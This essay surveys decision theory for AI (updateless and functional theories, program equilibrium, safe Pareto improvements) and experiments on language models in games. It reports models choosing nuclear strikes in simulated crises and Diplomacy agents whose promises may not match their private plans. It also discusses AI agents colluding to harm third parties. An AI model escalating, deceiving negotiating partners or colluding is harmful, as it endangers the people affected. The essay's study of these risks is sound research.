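That August, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory. Dai imagined an AI that knows its own code *S*, receives data *X*, and must choose an output. The AI considers every place in the world where *S*, or anything logically equivalent, runs on *X*, including the predictor's model of the AI, and works out what would follow from each possible output. In later versions, the AI chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every observation. It picks the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so it pays the $100.

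An updateless agent acts as if it had already made every commitment that would have been worth making, so it doesn't need a device like the $5,000 bet that Schelling's house buyer used to bind himself to a price.

Dai left two large problems open. One was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The other was how an AI should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, such as what a predictor's code will return. MIRI's researchers later developed logical induction, a theory of mathematical uncertainty, but it fitted badly with Dai's proposal because an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and those of a logical inductor are very poor.

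### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares offered a broader theory, in which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Your reasoning and an accurate model of it are linked in the same way, so under this theory you should take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, you may as well smoke, because the lesion isn't a model of your reasoning.

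They also describe a case in which both older theories do badly. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if you agree to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies 99 per cent of the time. Causal and evidential reasoners would see nothing to gain by paying once in town, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, they lose the equivalent of $990,000 on average. A functional reasoner would pay, so can promise honestly and is nearly always rescued.

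Blackmail works similarly. The victim in Ellsberg's lecture could doubt the threat, but Yudkowsky and Soares remove that doubt. Their blackmailer starts a program that can't be stopped and that will publish a secret, costing each side $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the victim will pay. A functional reasoner refuses. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, paying is better.

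To compare two outputs, an agent has to imagine its decision function returning a result that it doesn't return. This is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what else would then be true, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the theory's main drawback.

### A bomb in the box

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and who will never be in such a position again. Functional decision theory advises refusing, which seems insane to Schwarz because this person is already being blackmailed, even if people who refuse rarely are.

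Schwarz also criticizes the gap. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If the theory's impossible suppositions work the same way, then supposing a different output would imply that the box contains a million dollars, but also that it contains an impossible object such as a round square.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a starker case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there after predicting that you would go right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you chose. MacAskill objects that functional decision theory recommends the left box, bomb included. A policy of going left saves $100 and brings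 only a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, so it looks better in advance unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, who worked on these theories at MIRI, argued that the choice is optimal given the problem's stated probabilities, because almost everyone who adopts the policy finds no bomb. MacAskill thinks this is irrelevant for someone who can see the bomb.

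Much of the argument is about what a decision theory should assess. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to judge both acts and dispositions, so that defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. An AI developer has to choose a disposition, because the program is written before it faces any situations. The question of which disposition is best is therefore more natural for machines than for people, but this doesn't show that functional decision theory is the best answer. As Schwarz points out, an engineer could also build a vengeful causal reasoner, which would refuse blackmail because it enjoyed harming the blackmailer.

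MacAskill's objection about predictors is harder to answer. Suppose the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It has no model of your reasoning, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes, even if the predictions are as accurate as those of a predictor that does model you. It can also be unclear whether two machines are running the same function. A foreign calculator that adds a minus sign to every positive answer may be doing different arithmetic, or its makers may just use the sign differently.

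Demski answered that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because functional decision theory was meant to include several theories. He added that the updateless version has a clear standard of success in single-player problems, but acknowledged that this standard doesn't cover games with several players, which matter most for strategy.

In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as at an impasse. It suggests that the theory's supporters have really been studying which commitments an agent should make and keep, and that they should stop presenting their work as a rival account of rational choice. The recommendations stay the same, including the one about the bomb. This reframing makes the theory easier to accept and brings it close to what Schelling was doing in 1960.

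### Programs that read each other's code

A more productive line of research uses ordinary game theory. Two players each write a program to play a single round of prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. The payoffs are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) coined the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium between players who choose programs to play for them. In the simplest cooperative one, which R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had found in the 1980s, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If your opponent submits that program, you get 2 by submitting it too. If you submit any other program, your opponent's program defects and you get at most 1. Two identical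 programs of this kind cooperate in a single round, whereas Alchian and Williams needed repeated rounds to sustain cooperation.

The weakness is that the texts have to match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

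A more flexible program could run its opponent and copy the result. But if the opponent does the same, each runs the other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution was to have the program cooperate immediately with some small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise run the opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every earlier one copies it. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 1 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

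Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used proofs instead of simulation. Their FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other for ever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem rules this out. It applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic:

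- If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
- Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The system can verify this from their code.
- By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and does so.

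The two FairBots don't need to share any code and can even be written in different programming languages. A defector can't exploit them as long as the proof system proves only true statements. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot earns 3 by defecting against the program that cooperates with everyone, and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

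*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that none of this requires an unusual theory of rational choice. Each player's choice of program causes the other program's response, so causal reasoners can use these programs too.

Readable programs could in principle solve the commitment problem that Fearon described. If a rising power could hand next year's decisions to a program that its rival could read, the rival could rely on the bargain. But the rival would have to be sure that the program would make the decisions and that nobody would replace it. Current AI systems are also much harder to read than FairBot, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers and no one knows how to prove much about it. An exact comparison might still work between two copies of one model, though a small difference in their instructions could matter as much as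 the added comment. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reported only one published study of machine learning in program equilibrium.

Even when programs are perfectly readable, players still face the old problem of multiple equilibria. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, because no other program does better against one that defects whatever it reads. If the players are dividing something, each has a reason to submit a program that demands a large share regardless of the other program. Two such programs end in deadlock, like Schelling's buyer and seller who had each made a binding bet.

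### Making failure less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer looked for changes that would help both sides however they settled the choice between equilibria. They called these safe Pareto improvements. As *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines the idea for programs, a transformation *f* is safe if, for every pair of programs *p* and each player *i*,

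*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff. In words, nobody ever does worse than they would have done without the change.

Suppose two owners send AI agents to play Chicken with the earlier payoffs: 0 each if both swerve, −1 for the one that swerves and 1 for the other if only one does, and −10 each for a crash. The owners then find a way to make any crash less severe, so that each loses only 2. If the agents know this, each goes straight half the time in the mixed equilibrium instead of one time in ten, so they crash 25 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Each owner's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

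Now suppose the owners instruct both agents to play as if the payoff from a crash were still −10. The agents still collide 1 per cent of the time, but each owner's payoff from a collision is only −2, so the average payoff rises to −0.02. The owners don't have to know which equilibrium the agents would have reached. If one agent was always going to swerve, the payoffs stay the same, and if the agents were going to crash, both owners gain.

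This method avoids part of RAND's problem with missing numbers, because the owners need only agree that a scrape is better than a crash. But an owner could cheat by secretly telling an agent the true cost, so each owner must be able to check the other's instructions. The method also depends on assumptions about how the agents play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, assumes that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is plausible for software that considers only the payoffs, but less so for agents that respond to focal points, as Schelling's subjects did.

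### What was the work for?

MIRI's researchers described puzzles such as Newcomb's problem as signs that people don't properly understand good reasoning, and thought that developers without this understanding would be working blind. They did not expect anyone to build an AI by coding in functional decision theory. They compared their research to the theory of gravity. Designing a rocket is much easier for engineers who know the inverse-square law, even though it looks nothing like discovering that law.

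*On the purposes of decision theory research* gave a more cautious defence. Dai doubted that people would solve decision theory definitively, and thought an advanced AI would need to be able to find and correct flaws in its own decision-making. In Dai's view, studying the subject could still help researchers recognise how such flaws might make an AI unsafe. Dai conceded that the lack of clear recent progress counted against the work.

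Sceptics replied that updateless decision theory was little help in understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and would probably be no more help with the first powerful AI systems. Defenders answered that probability theory and ordinary game theory had helped people build such programs, and that the newer theories might do the same one day. This is possible, but engineers could use the older theories to calculate things, while the newer ones still lack a general method for working out what else would change if an agent's output were different.

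### MIRI's change of direction

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on this kind of theory, which it called agent foundations. In August 2016, Bensinger wrote on the institute's blog that MIRI planned to continue that work and begin a second programme on machine learning. The following year it moved most of its effort to other technical research.

MIRI's larger change of strategy came in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's new chief executive wrote that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now work mainly on seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people and on explaining the danger to the public, with research as its third priority.

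*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI and its agent foundations team were parting ways. In the comments, a staff member explained that the leadership no longer had enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, although he still thought it was better for the work to exist. Some former members looked for a new home through a network called AFFINE, which raised little money.

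Research has continued elsewhere, most visibly on the questions closest to game theory. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe Pareto improvements to the choice between different games, and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely they apply. Work on the foundations has progressed less. The 2026 proposal to recast decision theory as a theory of commitment leaves open a question that Yudkowsky and Soares raised in 2017, which is what else an agent should imagine changing when it imagines making a different choice.

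### How similar is this to RAND?

The Air Force paid RAND for help with decisions, so it is fair to ask which decisions game theory changed. MIRI's theorists, by contrast, wanted to clear up confusion before AI developers ran into it, so the fact that no AI company uses functional decision theory is only weak evidence that they failed. It would be stronger evidence if developers who knew the theory made no better choices than those who didn't, but nobody seems to have checked.

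RAND's analysts and the decision theorists working on AI safety both solved idealised problems and then needed something they couldn't get. RAND's analysts didn't know the Soviet leaders' payoffs, though better intelligence might have improved their estimates. Functional decision theory lacks an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and supplying one will take a new idea rather than more data, which makes it hard to predict when, or whether, it will come.

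RAND's analysts and MIRI's leaders also gave up for different reasons. RAND's analysts found that systems analysis could answer many of their sponsor's questions without modeling a complete game. MIRI's leaders had no better theory to turn to, but had come to believe that AI was advancing too fast for theory to catch up. That judgment was about timing, so it would hold even if the theory were correct.

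Program equilibrium is the part of this work most like RAND's duel games, since it has exact solutions that depend on what each side can observe. Better missile silos made RAND's launch-timing games less useful. Advances in engineering could have the opposite effect on program games if they let developers prove to one another what their systems will do.

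## Have computers and AI agents removed the obstacles RAND met?

In 1964, a RAND computer took two minutes to run a war game with 160 strategies on each side, or about 200 cases a second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a simulator of an online strategy game that runs at more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a frame is one moment of a game. But Dalkey's complaint that military games were too hard to compute needs reassessing.

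RAND also complained that real players don't follow equilibrium strategies, that nobody knows the payoffs, and that the theory works best with two players. AI might help with these problems too, because some players are now programs that researchers can copy and test.

### How a program learns from regret

RAND's analysts looked for solutions by comparing complete strategies. Modern programs usually learn by playing against themselves (self-play). *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains regret matching, a simple way to do this invented by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. After each round, a player works out how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, and adds this "regret" to a running total for that action. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, ignoring any negative totals.

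Take the bomber game from the start of this history. On the first night the bomber flies north and meets the fighters, so its chance of getting through is 20 per cent. It would have been 80 per cent on the southern route. South now has a regret of 60 and north has none, so on the second night the bomber flies south. The fighters have moved there too, and its chance is 40 per cent when it would have been 100 in the north. Both totals are now 60, so the commander tosses a coin on the third night. Suppose it sends the bomber north, and the fighters are back in the north. South gains another 60, and on the fourth night the commander flies north with probability

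60/(60 + 120) = 1/3.

This happens to be the minimax rule, but the next night's result will probably change it. The player's average behaviour settles down over many nights. Let *u* be the bomber's average chance so far, and suppose neither side's average regret is more than ε. Then no route would have given the bomber more than *u* + ε against the defender's average play, and no defence would have held it below *u* − ε against the commander's average play. The value of the game, 60, must lie between these limits. Regret matching drives ε towards zero, so the averages approach the one-in-three rule and the defender's coin toss. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states the general result that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching from these averages.

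A later version, counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a total for each action at each decision instead of for each complete plan. In RAND's two-strike air campaign, each side had 66⁶⁷ complete plans but only 66 options in the first strike and 66 in each of the 4,356 situations that could follow, so a program needs 287,562 totals for each side. The method also works when players can't see each other's moves, a case in which solving a game backwards fails.

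### Poker, Stratego and the limits of a score

Counterfactual regret minimisation appeared in 2007 and, according to *PokerSkill* (2026), transformed computer poker. Earlier programs followed hand-written rules and could not represent the conditional strategies that equilibrium play requires. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, after millions of processor-hours of computing. Its bluffs were mixed strategies of the kind Kahn and Mann had recommended to war colleges.

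Stratego is closer to war. Two players secretly arrange their armies on a board, and each has to work out what the other's pieces are. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10⁵³⁵ possible states. In 2022 a program called DeepNash reached third place among the human players on a large Stratego website. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reported play far above the best humans for a few thousand dollars of computing, when earlier attempts had cost millions. Straka and colleagues trained a program to play Generals.io, an online strategy game, for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the game's two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

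Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text and have had more trouble with poker. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) set leading models against a superhuman poker program. The models repeatedly misread their cards and misjudged which hands the opponent might hold, according to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026). In *PokerSkill*, a language model given written rules of thumb and no extra training played about as well as much more expensive systems.

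So computation is no longer a serious obstacle for a two-person zero-sum game with known rules and payoffs. Berkovitz and Dresher's air campaign would be a small problem today. A program can learn Stratego by playing millions of games because the rules are exact and complete, and every game ends in a clear win, loss or draw. But nobody has such rules for an air war. A program trained on a simulated air war would become expert at the simulation, including its mistakes, and Dalkey's point that analysts had no way to check their simplifications would still apply.

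Computing power also helps less when a game is not zero-sum. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that even a stricter form of regret minimisation leads only to a "correlated equilibrium" in such games, a weaker idea in which players may coordinate through a shared signal. The two squadrons that can't talk could reach a correlated equilibrium by agreeing beforehand to fly east if a radio station plays music at noon and west if it doesn't. Both always flying east would also be an equilibrium, as would both always flying west. A faster computer can list these possibilities, but the squadrons still wouldn't know which one to expect of each other.

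### AI models in the prisoner's dilemma

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most had 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit for tat, and of two language models. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner nothing. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models these payoffs and the chance that the match would end after each round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. After each phase, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

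By the same reasoning that Nash applied to Alchian and Williams, two players who each cooperate until the other defects are in equilibrium if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2,

where δ is the chance of another round. Cooperation can therefore last if the match has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending each time, but not if the chance is 75 per cent. These are the shares of moves in which two of the models cooperated, in per cent:

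| Chance of the match ending after each round | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 88 |
| 25 | 77 | 87 |
| 75 | 2 | 96 |

Gemini did what the theory predicts, and OpenAI's model did the opposite. In the last tournament in the table, OpenAI's model died out by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. In one explanation of its choice, OpenAI's model mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end but cooperated to build trust. Both models were small and are now old, and the researchers ran each tournament only once. The table is therefore better evidence that models can differ greatly than of how any current model plays.

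A larger problem is that the same model may play quite differently if someone rewrites its instructions. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds with the same payoffs. The instructions described each copy as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The copies cooperated 98 per cent of the time when this description was a paragraph of prose, but 23 per cent of the time when it was a bulleted list with the same meaning. The largest effect of changing the format was about as big for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for GPT-5.2, half as big for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 8 percentage points for a DeepSeek model.

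A gap like this could reverse a decision. In the stag-hunt version of the AI race, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back too, so a 98 per cent chance would favour holding back and a 23 per cent chance would not.

An earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), also found that moral language in the game's description generally made the models more cooperative. It argues that researchers should claim no more from such simulations than their tests of alternative designs support. Human subjects respond to wording too, but an experimenter who gets 98 per cent from one format has no reason to suspect that another would give 23 per cent without trying it.

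### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three language models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the action knew the change was accidental.

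At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident replaced a model's less extreme choice.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in crises without a deadline, and won six of eight in crises with one. Payne takes this as evidence that time pressure transformed its behaviour. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

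RAND's own crisis games give another reason for caution, because people used nuclear weapons only in the mathematicians' version. Payne's models behaved like the players in that version, but he didn't have people play the same game for comparison, so some of the escalation may come from the game's design.

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game at no risk. The instructions stressed winning and never mentioned civilians or ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of trials in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already far ahead, the rates were 40 per cent in English and zero in Japanese.

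Touchent then kept the English prompt for the second case and added an instruction to reason in a particular language. Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. A bad translation can't explain the difference, because the prompt was in English both times. The instruction to write out an analysis in English alone raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Five of the other models launched in most trials whatever the language.

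*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. It asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since the two countries might have good reasons to act differently.

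GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis without a deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Board game in English, defenceless opponent | Every trial |
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalation scenarios | Under 2 per cent of answers |

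These numbers do not measure the same thing, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when it answers a single question. But someone who had seen only one of the studies could easily have concluded that GPT-5.2 was reckless or restrained, depending on the study.

### What the experiments can predict

These experiments are weaker evidence about governments than the one Flood and Dresher ran in 1950, which had human subjects. Payne hopes simulations will become a powerful tool for studying strategy once researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning. This will be hard for nuclear war because, as he points out, no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use.

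Experiments are potentially much better evidence about AI agents than about statesmen. Flood and Dresher had one game and one pair of players, Alchian and Williams, who stood in for statesmen. Researchers can now test the actual model that a company or ministry plans to use, and can repeat the test thousands of times. But the result may depend on the exact instructions, so Jensen and colleagues say that anyone who uses such a system should test it with the same instructions, documents and tools it will have in use.

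AI has made it easier for owners to predict how their own agents will behave, but has done little to help them predict the behaviour of an opponent's agents. A rival usually won't have an agent's instructions, and the owner can change them at any time. Agents that could read and verify each other's code would be an exception.

### Does anyone know what an AI agent wants?

A theorist knows the payoffs for a program like the Generals.io player. Its designers rewarded it only for winning, so a win can be entered as 1 and a loss as 0. Payoffs are harder to determine for language models. In the 75 per cent tournament, OpenAI's model had instructions to maximise its score, yet it cooperated almost every time, even though defecting would have earned more. A theorist can't tell from its choices alone whether it reasoned badly or valued something other than points, and the payoff table would differ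 in the two cases.

Payne favours the second kind of explanation for GPT-5.2. In crises without a deadline, it often recognised that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, but still held back. Payne suggests that training, in which human raters reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, had taught it to avoid escalation for its own sake. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

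The numbers in a prompt are therefore not the same as an agent's payoffs. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten doesn't change how they should play, just as measuring a table in millimetres instead of centimetres doesn't make it longer. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests models by rescaling a prisoner's dilemma, so that payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that the scale affects how much models cooperate.

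In another experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how each player ranked the outcomes and how similar the two players were, but gave no numerical payoffs. The models' written reasoning shows that they usually filled in the standard textbook payoffs and calculated with those. Hitch had warned that analysts seldom had reliable figures for such calculations. A government that asks a language model for strategic advice may get a precise answer without noticing that the model supplied the figures behind it.

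In principle, researchers could measure an AI agent's payoffs far better than RAND could measure those of Soviet leaders. They could offer it thousands of gambles and find the odds at which it switches from one to another, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern defined utility. But the method works only if the agent chooses consistently. If a model threatens nuclear war in two runs out of five and recommends diplomacy in the other three, a theorist can give it a utility function only by assuming that it values the two equally, which is hard to believe.

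So the payoff problem no longer applies to programs that designers train on a score, but it remains for the agents that people are more likely to consult about strategy. Using AI may make the problem harder, because an analyst would need to know what the agent values as well as what its owner wants. No one has found a better answer to Helmer's question about countries since 1948.

### More than two players

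Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe before the First World War. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum overall, but that players need allies to make much progress. The game is therefore a much larger version of the problem Tom, Dick and Harry faced when any two of them could rob the third.

In 2022 Meta introduced two programs for Diplomacy: Diplodocus for a version without conversation, and Cicero for the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Zijlstra, a strong player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), remembered a game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into his Austrian home territory early on. Experienced players often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

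Meta's researchers trained Diplodocus through self-play but also kept it close to the way people play, because programs that practise only with each other can develop habits that human partners don't understand. Schelling would have expected this problem, since a program can't work out focal points from the rules alone.

The more recent *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests ordinary language models in the full game. A model has to summarise what it agreed to in each round of negotiations, then state privately whether it intends to keep its word. This gives researchers a record of a player's plans to compare with its promises, which RAND never had. The record is less reliable if a model's later actions don't match what it wrote about its plans.

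Outside board games, companies are beginning to deploy agents that deal with many others at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The two squadrons that fly to different airfields, even though both wanted to meet, are an example of miscoordination. Conflict arises when agents' goals differ, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, for example if sellers' agents learn to keep prices high together. Training agents to cooperate more may reduce conflict but make collusion worse.

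The report also lists conditions that make these failures more likely, including private information and an inability to make commitments, the two main causes of war in Fearon's account. This part of game theory has proved useful for describing what could go wrong among AI agents. Estimating how often it will go wrong is harder, because testing agents one at a time can be misleading.

Ye and colleagues found that changing GPT-5.2's description from prose to a list altered its cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against simple opponents such as tit for tat. When two copies played each other, the change was 75 points, because each reacted to the other's defections. Interaction also magnified the effect in the Claude and Gemini models, but reduced it in the DeepSeek model. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, a similar change in the descriptions altered which agents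 replied to one another, and therefore the structure of the network.

Programs can now play some many-player games well, which is progress since 1960. But theorists still can't predict which alliances will form or last, and experiments so far suggest that replacing people with AI agents doesn't make this easier.
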